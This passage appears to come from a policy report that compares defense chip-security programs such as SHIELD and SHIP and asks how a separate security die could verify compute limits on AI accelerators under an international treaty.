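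The Pentagon's offices judge the suppliers and evidence for chips that the Pentagon or its contractors buy, which makes disagreements easier to settle. For example, senior officials could approve the satellite-navigation chip's alternative security plan without needing agreement from anyone outside the US government.

SHIELD and the university projects fit this description less well. DARPA imagined a server owned by the chip industry, and Bernstein and colleagues aimed part of their pitch at brand owners, offering help in prosecuting counterfeiters. The control plane was for any customer willing to pay for extra security. In all the cases, the person relying on the check wanted it to work and could accept whoever ran it. None of the designers had to satisfy two parties that distrusted each other, as a treaty would require.

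Even within one government, agencies struggled to settle who should do the verifying. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense’s Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022) describes a plan for the Navy's Crane center and the NSA to lead quantifiable assurance together, with the NSA analyzing the threats. In April 2021 the head of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate declined the role because the agency could not expand its capacity in time. The NSA still published the assurance levels and the guides later, but Coleman's panel found in 2023 that no group had the sole job of creating and testing chip assurance standards for all the national security agencies.

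### Who gained from the extra die

Intel had a commercial reason to put another company's converter into its package. Poonjolai and colleagues write that SHIP packages reduce size, weight and power by a factor of eight to ten compared with separate components. That is Intel's own figure, but even a much smaller reduction would matter to someone fitting electronics into an aircraft.

Under DARPA's plan, the chip's manufacturer would put the SHIELD dielet inside the package, according to Scientific American. RFID Journal reports that the companies reading the dielets would include electronic-system builders that want to check parts before assembly. The dielet did not make its host chip faster, smaller or cheaper. The chipmaker would therefore bear the cost while system builders got much of the benefit, unless the chipmaker could charge more for a protected part.

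SRI's team tried to give chipmakers other reasons to join. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the same system could report incidents automatically, deactivate recalled products and collect information about how goods move through the supply chain. A chipmaker might pay for those services even if counterfeiting cost it little, but there is no public sign that any did.

SHIP and SHIELD are only two cases, and they differ in many other ways. DARPA's funding also got SRI's dielet into a Kyocera package, although the dielet offered Kyocera no obvious product advantage, so public money can evidently get a security die into a prototype. Whether the integrator gains from the die starts to matter when that money runs out and someone has to pay for production.

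#### Paying for research and paying for chips

SHIP's second phase was worth more than seven times DARPA's three main SHIELD awards combined. The current ten-year GlobalFoundries contract is far larger than either and, unlike them, pays for a continuing supply of chips.

Most accredited suppliers never had such a contract. Accreditation only helped a company bid for government work and did not guarantee yearly business, according to *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (Blessing, 2025). This helps explain why the National Academies found suppliers that could not recover the cost of qualifying.

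SHIP's managers planned for customers early. The US Department of Defense says its lead contractors' work on known threats shaped the requirements. The call for the follow-on project, NSTXL's *Stimulating Transition for Advanced Microelectronics Packaging (STAMP)*, was meant to move SHIP's four planned packages into approved military programs. SHIELD, by contrast, scheduled trials at equipment makers only for its last phase.

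The Pentagon had an office that could have taken over SHIELD. *Trusted and Assured Microelectronics* (2017), a budget document from the Office of the Secretary of Defense, describes a program that would bring together the Trusted Foundry, supplier accreditation and the department's chip-security laboratories. That October, Muldavin (2017) listed assurance technologies from DARPA and IARPA among the resources the program would use, and help for weapons programs among its tasks. Officials had therefore seen the need to move research into use, but no public document seems to show that the program adopted SHIELD dielets or split manufacturing.

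It is also unclear what chipmakers would charge for extra protection. Coleman's panel wanted them to offer it as an option on their ordinary production lines, though each company would decide whether to sell it. Estimates of the cost of adding protection for classified designs ranged from $200 million to $5 billion. The panel said it could not trust such figures without a supporting analysis.

### Technical success and adoption

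SHIELD is the clearest case of a working technology without known customers, although its resistance to skilled attackers remains unproven.

The other cases are weaker evidence that good technology goes unused. Split manufacturing was only a partial technical success, and the control plane and NYU's interposer never got far enough for anyone to adopt them. SHIP partly contradicts the pattern because its packages attracted customers, though the Pentagon paid some of them to start.

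### Why so few buyers came

#### Small orders

The Pentagon's small orders are a well-documented obstacle to custom chips. The National Academies find that even raising an order from 10,000 units to 100,000 would fall short of the scale modern chip development needs, and that attempts to combine orders have largely failed.

The numbers are even less favorable for SHIELD. At the target price of one cent, 100,000 dielets would bring in $1,000 and use about a fortieth of one wafer. Military orders could never have supported a dielet business, but DARPA wanted dielets in ordinary commercial parts, which sell in enormous numbers. Small military orders explain why the Pentagon could not create the market alone, but not why commercial chipmakers stayed away.

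#### No rule requiring a dielet

The absence of a mandate is a better explanation for SHIELD. Blessing lists a series of Pentagon and government-wide rules on chips from the years when SHIELD was under development or shortly before:

- In 2012 the Pentagon required the trusted-foundry approach for custom chips.
- In 2013 it set a policy for keeping counterfeits out of its supply chains, and a 2014 purchasing rule covered detecting and avoiding counterfeit electronics.
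- A 2016 rule let contractors recover some of the costs of dealing with counterfeits if they had an approved detection system and reported what they found.
- In 2019 the government extended the reporting of suspected counterfeits to contractors and subcontractors more generally.

As Blessing describes them, none of these rules required an authentication chip, so contractors had little reason to ask chipmakers for dielets. Blessing concludes more broadly that the department has been quick to fund semiconductor research but slow to make policy on how it obtains and uses chips, a pattern that SHIELD fits well.

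The Trusted Foundry program was backed by a purchasing rule and is still running after 22 years. The rule may have helped the program last, but the program also had large purchase contracts, so the comparison can't show how much the rule contributed. In February 2024 the Pentagon tightened the rule by requiring a senior official's approval for purchases from suppliers outside the program.

A mandate also needs a usable method. Congress told the Pentagon to set security standards for its chip purchases by January 1, 2021. The DoD Inspector General found that the department missed the deadline, which officials blamed on a late start, the pandemic and staff turnover. The NSA's first guide for custom chips came out more than five years after that deadline. By then, according to Blessing, a 2025 instruction already required evidence-based assurance in chip decisions.

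#### Readers, databases and rival tags

Cost may have mattered, but the public figures are too incomplete to show whether the whole system was affordable. A one-cent dielet would have been far cheaper than competing security devices, and RFID Journal called the planned reader inexpensive. Nobody seems to have published a price for the reader, for running the server over a weapon's lifetime, or for adding an insertion step to a packaging line.

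Buyers could also have chosen plant-DNA inks or diamond-dust tags, but no available account describes a buyer who compared either with SHIELD and rejected SHIELD. Such an account would be the best evidence that competition mattered.

#### Security on the main die

The timing fits the idea that on-chip security displaced the dielet. Serge Leef, SHIELD's last manager, was looking for customers while preparing AISS, the program that put protections on the host die. He told AFCEA that AISS would build in all of the two or three dozen ways to make chips more secure. A chip company that expected free or cheap design software from AISS had a reason to wait.

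However, AISS was for digital chips, and counterfeiters also copy simpler parts. Analog chips and transistors together account for 33 percent of reported counterfeiting incidents, according to figures that Bernstein and colleagues cite. If on-chip security had been the main reason SHIELD lacked customers, some buyers should still have used its dielets in those parts. Apparently none did, so AISS can explain only some of the weak demand.

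#### Slow weapons programs

Another possible cause is that Pentagon research and weapons programs run on different schedules. Bernstein and colleagues quote a report to the defense secretary that describes 15-year programs, managers who stay three years and budgets that last one year. SHIELD was supposed to take four years, so the designers of a new weapon might not be ready to choose its parts until after DARPA's money had run out. One of the customers Leef hoped for was a weapons platform still in early planning. SHIP faced the same delays, but its managers obtained more money to help contractors through them.

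Better supply-chain checks are still needed. GAO (2025) reports that the Pentagon relies on more than 200,000 suppliers and that its efforts have given it little insight into the vast majority of them.

The best-supported explanations for SHIELD's failure to spread are that no rule required it and that those who would have paid for it were not those who would have benefited. These explanations are hard to separate, because a rule would have forced chipmakers to pay whether or not they benefited. Comparing SHIELD with SHIP does not settle the question, because SHIP had more money, earlier contact with customers and a product that improved performance, any of which could explain its better result. A fairer comparison would need a security die program with the same support as SHIP, and none is publicly known.

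Even buyers with a great deal at stake limit what they will spend on security. Coleman's panel knew of no Pentagon program that had made chips to reduce risk regardless of cost.

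## What carries over to AI accelerators under a treaty

Under a treaty, governments could require a security die and settle who pays for it, which could remove the two obstacles that best explain why SHIELD did not spread. But in the Pentagon's programs, one government could decide which suppliers to trust, while two rival states would have to agree on each supplier or find a way to manage without trusting it.

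### What the die would have to do

The most detailed proposal for such a die is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. The British research agency ARIA commissioned three reports on it, all dated April 2025. Petrie and colleagues give an overview, and Petrie and Aarne cover the engineering. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) covers the use in treaties.

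A flexHEG device adds a guarantee processor and a sealed enclosure to an AI accelerator. The guarantee processor sits between the accelerator and everything outside the device, checks the accelerator's work and signs statements about it with a private key. The enclosure surrounds both chips. If someone breaks in, sensors erase the key, and they can also ruin the accelerator by blowing many microscopic fuses on it. Petrie and colleagues keep this tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. The guarantee processor could be a plug-in part, a block on an existing die or a separate chiplet, which would be a security die.

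The requirements for the enclosure depend on the treaty. If states only have to prove what they have done, the enclosure only has to ensure that tampering leaves traces an inspector can find, because a state that openly smashes its devices has already shown that it is leaving the treaty. If the die also has to prevent forbidden work, it must disable the accelerator before an attacker gets past it, even after the state has quit.

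Some proposed treaties limit the number of arithmetic operations that go into training an AI model. No single accelerator can report that number, since a large model trains on thousands of them that constantly exchange results. Petrie and Aarne sketch a way to count:

1. The operator switches every accelerator off and on again to clear its memory. Each guarantee processor picks a new session number and starts its count at zero.
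2. While its accelerator works, the processor adds the operations to its own entry in a log.
3. Whenever the accelerator sends data to another one, the processor sends its whole log along.
4. The receiving processor adds any entries it lacks. If both logs have an entry for the same accelerator, it keeps the higher count.
5. When the finished model leaves the cluster, the processor adds up the log and signs a statement, for example that the total is below the treaty's limit. It does not have to reveal the total.

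The separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose one accelerator performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. With a single running total, the first would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000, instead of the 3,000 it reports with separate entries.

A developer could try to cheat by saving a half-trained model, loading it again as if it were ordinary data and restarting the operation count from zero. Petrie and Aarne suggest having an auditor vouch for outside data, or accepting it only after a delay of perhaps three months. With that delay and a limit of 10²⁶ operations, a developer who wanted 10²⁷ would need ten runs with nine delays between them, which would take more than two years.

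For a million accelerators, the log would take up about 30 megabytes, roughly 750,000 times the memory in Northrop's SHIELD dielet. The die would also have to handle a lot of traffic. An H100 moves about 3,000 gigabytes a second to and from its memory, but 128 to and from the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the memory traffic would take about 11 percent of the chip's computing power, and encrypting the network traffic about 0.5 percent. A die on the network side would therefore have much less traffic to handle, but it would get less direct evidence of what the accelerator is doing.

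### How soon it might work

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate how feasible many such measures are and how long each would take to design and put in place:

| Measure | Feasibility | Years |
|---|---|---|
| A verifiable identity for each chip | High | 1–3 |
| Chips that show tampering | High | 1–5 |
| Secure signing on the chip | Medium | 1–3 |
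| Chips that disable themselves on tampering | Medium | 1–5 |
| Complete flexHEG | Medium | 2–5 |

"High" means they know of no major technical obstacle, and "medium" means fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining problems in a year. They assume political will like that in the United States after the September 11 attacks. They call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the figures.

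SHIELD's history gives some reason for caution. Its dielets only proved an identity and recorded tampering, the two tasks that Scher and Thiergart rate as most feasible. Even so, DARPA was still testing prototypes five years after it proposed the program. A treaty project might have far more money and urgency, but it would face stronger attackers.

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027. They thought an outside project costing $10 million to $100 million could do this in two to four years if the parts fitted existing hardware easily. If chipmakers had to build the processor into new accelerators, the wait could be 3.7 to 7.9 years, because redesigning the accelerators might take one to four years and older ones would stay useful for advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9. In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten still described the methods for controlling known chips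 as proposed but not final, so the 2027 target looks very hard to meet.

Koopmanschap and Barten combine checks on the chip with inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network use, and reruns of declared work, rather than relying on a die alone. If doubt remains, inspectors can have the power cut. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to be technically enough for facilities that inspectors know about. But they do not work out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and they leave out legal and commercial obstacles.

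Neither SHIELD nor SHIP appears in the reference lists of Petrie and Aarne, Scher and Thiergart, or Koopmanschap and Barten. For physical security, Petrie and Aarne draw instead on tamper-resistant cryptographic modules and the seals that inspectors use on nuclear material.

### SHIELD with two rival states

Suppose that two rival states agree to put a SHIELD-like die beside every large AI accelerator. Every role in the original program changes:

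| Role | In SHIELD | Under the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the chip | Wants to know whether it is genuine | Is the party under inspection and may attack the die |
| Designer of the die | An American contractor | Both states, or a project whose design both have reviewed |
| Foundry | One that the contractor chose | One that both states watch, or one from each side |
| Key loading | A wafer-test station | The die makes its own key while both states watch |
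| Insertion | A chipmaker, packager or SHIELD facility | A packager that both states watch |
| Checking answers | A server with a copy of every secret key | Anyone with a list of public keys |
| Response to an alarm | The buyer rejects the part | Inspectors investigate, and the governments may end up in a dispute |

#### The owner as attacker

A SHIELD buyer had no reason to attack the dielet, but a state under inspection might have thousands of accelerators and can practice opening as many as it likes in its own laboratory until it learns to leave no trace. Petrie and Aarne imagine hundreds of specialists working in secret, or thousands if the state breaks the treaty openly.

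They believe that state attackers can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, although the cost per device is hard to estimate. When they wrote, only four devices on sale had the top rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for cryptographic modules. The makers publish little about how the defenses work. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, but researchers broke an older IBM module.

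The effort needed to compromise each device matters because different violations require different numbers of chips. Aarne and Petrie point out that a secret training run needs many compromised accelerators, whereas stealing a powerful model might need only one. If a skilled team took a week to open each enclosure, preparing 10,000 accelerators would take almost 200 team-years. That would seriously hinder secret training, but it would hardly hinder a thief who needed only one accelerator.

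SHIELD's defense against the owner would also be incomplete. A state could leave the fragile die in place and send it false data about the accelerator's work. The enclosure would have to protect the wires between the two chips as well as the die.

Inspectors would also need a register of every device and its owner, so they could pick devices at random and check them for damage. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each device record when it was off, because a state would probably switch a device off before opening it. The owner would have to explain any periods when the device was off.

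#### Signing keys in place of shared keys

With SHIELD's shared keys, anyone who could check a dielet could also imitate it, so the check would be almost worthless between two rival states. If the inspecting state held the keys, it could fake evidence against its rival. If the owner held them, it could fake valid answers for a chip being used in violation of the treaty. If both held them, neither could be sure that a correct answer came from the dielet.

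A digital signature separates checking from answering. Each die has a private key, *s*, that never leaves it, and a matching public key, *p*, that anyone may have. An inspector sends a fresh random number, *N*, and the die returns a report, *M*, with a signature:

σ = Sign(*s*, *N* ‖ *M*)

The symbol ‖ again joins the two values end to end. Anyone can use *p* to confirm that σ matches *N* and *M*, but *p* does not help them produce a new signature.

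The die should create *s* itself so that no factory has a copy. Jin and van Dijk had already proposed a similar step for SHIELD, but the server still needed each dielet's key. Petrie and Aarne suggest that every party monitoring production publish its own list of public keys so that outsiders can compare the lists. The parties still have to see each key come from a real die, because a state that secretly added a key made on an ordinary computer could use it to sign anything.

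A dishonest designer could also sabotage the random numbers from which the die makes its key. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the NSA weakened two American standards, one of which, Dual_EC_DRBG, was a method for generating random numbers. To guard against this, each state could feed its own secret random number into the die, so that neither could predict the key alone. The owner also risks having data stolen, because some signature methods use a new random number for each signature, and a sabotaged die could hide the data in that number. The states would do better to choose a method that doesn't use a new random number for each signature.

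Whoever can change the die's software controls what it signs. Petrie and Aarne propose that the die accept an update only if an agreed number of parties have approved it. Under a treaty between two states, both would have to approve, so either could also block an urgent security repair.

#### Making the die and putting it in

Neither state would accept a die just because the other's officials had approved the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose that representatives of each bloc be present throughout production, along with cameras. Engineers could lock the machines to the agreed design, so that an international official would have to authorize any other design. A separate organization would test each die at a randomly chosen site.

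The Trusted Foundry program relies on government clearances to vet staff. Aarne and Petrie instead want background checks that look for ties to national intelligence agencies, so work for a government might count against someone.

Inspectors would then take about one in every 1,000 finished devices, try to break into them, and compare some of them with the design in detail. This sample would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one bad device if the production run contained 1,000 of them, and about a 10 percent chance if it contained 100. The sample would also cost much more than SHIELD's would have, because each device contains an accelerator. Customers would receive devices at random, so a state that had sabotaged a batch could not count on getting it.

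Having a rival's engineers watch production would repair a weakness in quantifiable assurance, because a dishonest foundry would find it harder to falsify its records. But the foundry would have to let those engineers in, and an advanced plant has many trade secrets unrelated to the security die. A separate die helps because the states could make it at a plant with fewer trade secrets.

If the states cannot agree on one die, Aarne and Petrie suggest using two, one from each bloc. The device would lock unless both dies gave the same answer, so neither bloc could approve a forbidden training run by itself. But either bloc could stop a permitted run, and a rigged die could shut down a rival's accelerators. They also mention using three processors and a majority vote, but the states would then have to agree on who made the third. Using two dies would raise the added cost from perhaps 5 percent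 to 10 percent, and both sides would still have to trust the enclosure around them.

#### False alarms

If a SHIELD sensor gave a false alarm, the buyer would lose one part, but under a treaty the same fault could look like evidence that a government had cheated.

An inspector working remotely could not tell a security die that had failed from one that had erased its key after an attack. Accelerators fail often enough to make this a practical problem. Petrie and Aarne cite a Meta training run on 16,000 H100s that was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, almost nine times a day. Hardware problems caused most of the unexpected interruptions. Some failures would stop the security die from responding.

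Even a good sensor would produce mostly false alarms if cheating were rare. If a state has 100,000 accelerators and each has a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm in a year, there would be about 100 false alarms a year, or two a week. If the state also tampers with five devices and the sensors catch all five, about 95 percent of the alarms are still false. A state could also trigger alarms deliberately until inspectors stopped taking them seriously.

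Petrie and Aarne aim to keep false alarms rare, but the states would also need an agreed procedure for handling those that occur. Draper's SHIELD sensor could not reliably distinguish heat from X-rays, so its readings would be a poor basis for accusing a state of tampering. A treaty device should have separate sensors for different causes and store their readings where the tamper response does not erase them. Aarne and Petrie would also send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction, since a state could otherwise report a device as broken and keep it.

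### Getting the die into the package

Intel's stress tests in SHIP suggest that existing methods could physically join a security die to an accelerator. How much wiring the die needs depends on what it checks. Intel's interface in SHIP carried up to about 120 gigabytes a second. One such interface could carry almost all of an H100's network traffic, but carrying its memory traffic would take 25. At the density of Intel's original version, they would cover nearly 140 square millimeters, more than a sixth of a very large accelerator die. Newer interfaces are denser, but a die that checked all the memory traffic would still not be small or cheap.

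SHIP is a weaker precedent for getting the manufacturer's permission, because an accelerator maker would not gain from a monitor as Intel gained from the outside converter. Petrie and Aarne expect that building flexHEG into an accelerator would require a lot of help from its manufacturer and that trade secrets could be an obstacle. Someone would have to persuade or compel the manufacturer to help.

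High-bandwidth memory may be a closer precedent than SHIP, since accelerator makers already package other companies' memory stacks beside their own dies. Petrie and Aarne note that memory makers are trying to add processors to the stacks, and they suggest running the treaty's checks on those processors. The accelerator needs the memory to work, so its owner couldn't simply remove the stacks to avoid the checks. The states would then have to trust the three memory makers.

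A treaty could also rely on security hardware outside the accelerator package. Petrie and Aarne's preferred project for outside developers is a modified network controller, the part that connects accelerators to the rest of a data center. It is a separate component that a different company can supply, as Amazon does for some of its Nvidia systems. The data center's operator would have to cooperate, but nobody would have to redesign the accelerator.

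### Buying power and legal force

The Pentagon was too small a customer to set terms, but treaty governments could require a security die in every accelerator sold. They would need to regulate very few companies, because production is concentrated. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that high-end AI chips for data centers made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced in 2023, or fewer than one in 400,000. A rule could cover these chips without applying to the rest of the industry.

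*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an agreement among the states that host production of the latest AI chips. These states could require security features in every chip, including hardware that reports the chip's location. Buyers outside the agreement would have to accept the features or go without the chips.

This would solve the adoption problem but not the problem of trust between rivals. If one bloc makes all the chips and the security dies, a rule is easier to enforce, but the other bloc has good reason to suspect a back door and is less likely to accept the rule. The concentration of production also may not last, because Chinese companies are designing their own accelerators and trying to catch up with TSMC. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that no technical mechanism could stop a country with its own chip plants from making accelerators without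 the die.

A rule would also change the economics. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers might accept an extra cost of 1 to 2 percent ordinarily, 5 percent to satisfy a regulation, and 20 percent if political leaders strongly supported the plan. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chipmakers might even gain customers, because governments confident in their ability to monitor chips might restrict exports less. They add that the confidence required might be extremely high.

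However, making a requirement legally binding cannot speed up the engineering. States could miss a treaty's deadline by years, as the Pentagon did with the chip security standards that Congress ordered.

A rule for new chips also would not cover existing ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which researchers could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Under a treaty, a state could use those chips to break the rules while all its registered dies sent accurate reports.

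### Which lessons carry over

The lessons from the defense programs that carry over unchanged are mostly about materials and circuits. The ones that do not carry over depended on having one government in charge or on an owner who wanted the check to work.

| Lesson from the defense programs | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A genuine die proves little about its host unless someone has tied the two together | Yes | The gap is physical and exists whoever does the checking |
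| A small, simple die is easier to inspect than an accelerator | Yes | It has fewer circuits to scan and compare |
| Dies from different makers can survive in one advanced package | Yes | Heat and damp affect the joints in the same way under a treaty |
| Fresh challenges expose recorded answers | With changes | Rival states need signing keys in place of shared ones |
| Sensors can reveal tampering | With changes | The owner can practice attacks, and a false alarm can cause a dispute |
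| Records and random samples can partly replace trust in a factory | With changes | Both states must watch the measurements, and neither may choose the samples |
| An older plant can make the security die | With changes | Both states must accept the plant, and a die that repeats some of the accelerator's work may need a newer process |
| A government can vet the factory and its staff | No | The rival has no reason to accept that government's judgment |
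| One operator can hold all the secret keys | No | The operator could forge any die's answers |
| The die needs no wire to its host | No | Without one, it cannot tell what the accelerator is doing |
| The buyer is too small to set terms | No | Treaty governments can regulate the few companies involved |

The use of manufacturing records is the least certain to carry over. The Pentagon's reviewers struggled to get usable data even from friendly companies under contract. Foreign inspectors would ask for more data, and the companies would have more reason to refuse.

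### The case for a separate die

The best reason to keep the die separate is that both states could examine it without learning the accelerator maker's secrets. The same die could also serve accelerators from several companies in both countries, so inspectors would have to learn only one design.

Security features built into high-performance chips have a poor record by comparison. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, individual researchers with little money have repeatedly bypassed leading companies' protections. Most of these chips also seem to go on sale before leading outside experts have tried to break them. Aarne and Petrie blame buyers who cannot judge a chip's security and companies' rush to beat competitors. A separate project could spend more time on a smaller design.

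Scher and Thiergart favor a processor next to the accelerator in the near term, because designing one small chip that both sides trust is likely to be much easier than redesigning every accelerator. Given three to five years, they would probably prefer to build the checks into the accelerator itself, which could be more secure. A separate die is easier to disconnect and can check mainly the traffic that reaches it.

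These arguments suggest that a separate security die makes most sense while rivals distrust each other's chipmakers and need a solution soon. They would need the die less if they later designed an accelerator together.

### How the defense precedents could mislead

SHIELD may make the task look easier than it is. Its designers mainly expected counterfeiters and dishonest dealers, whereas a security die under a treaty would have to do a much harder job while its owner attacked it. Cryptographic modules and nuclear seals may be better guides because their designers expected attacks by people with physical access to the device, although researchers have reportedly broken some of the older seals.

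SHIELD could also make the task look harder than it is. Governments that required the die would not have to search for customers the way DARPA did. SHIELD had a one-cent price limit, a tiny power supply and no wires because it had to protect cheap parts. An accelerator can draw more than 1,000 watts and costs far more than a typical counterfeit part, so engineers could use a larger die with better cryptography.

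A treaty might also not need a security die at the start. Scher and Thiergart think that within a year, inspectors could use special network equipment and cameras to limit the connections between groups of accelerators. These limits would require no new chips, so neither state would have to trust the other's foundry. A group of perhaps 128 chips could exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the rest of the data center. The slow connection would be enough to answer users' written questions but not for the group to join an efficient large training run. The limits could block some permitted uses, such as processing video, and might stop working if developers learned to train over slower connections.
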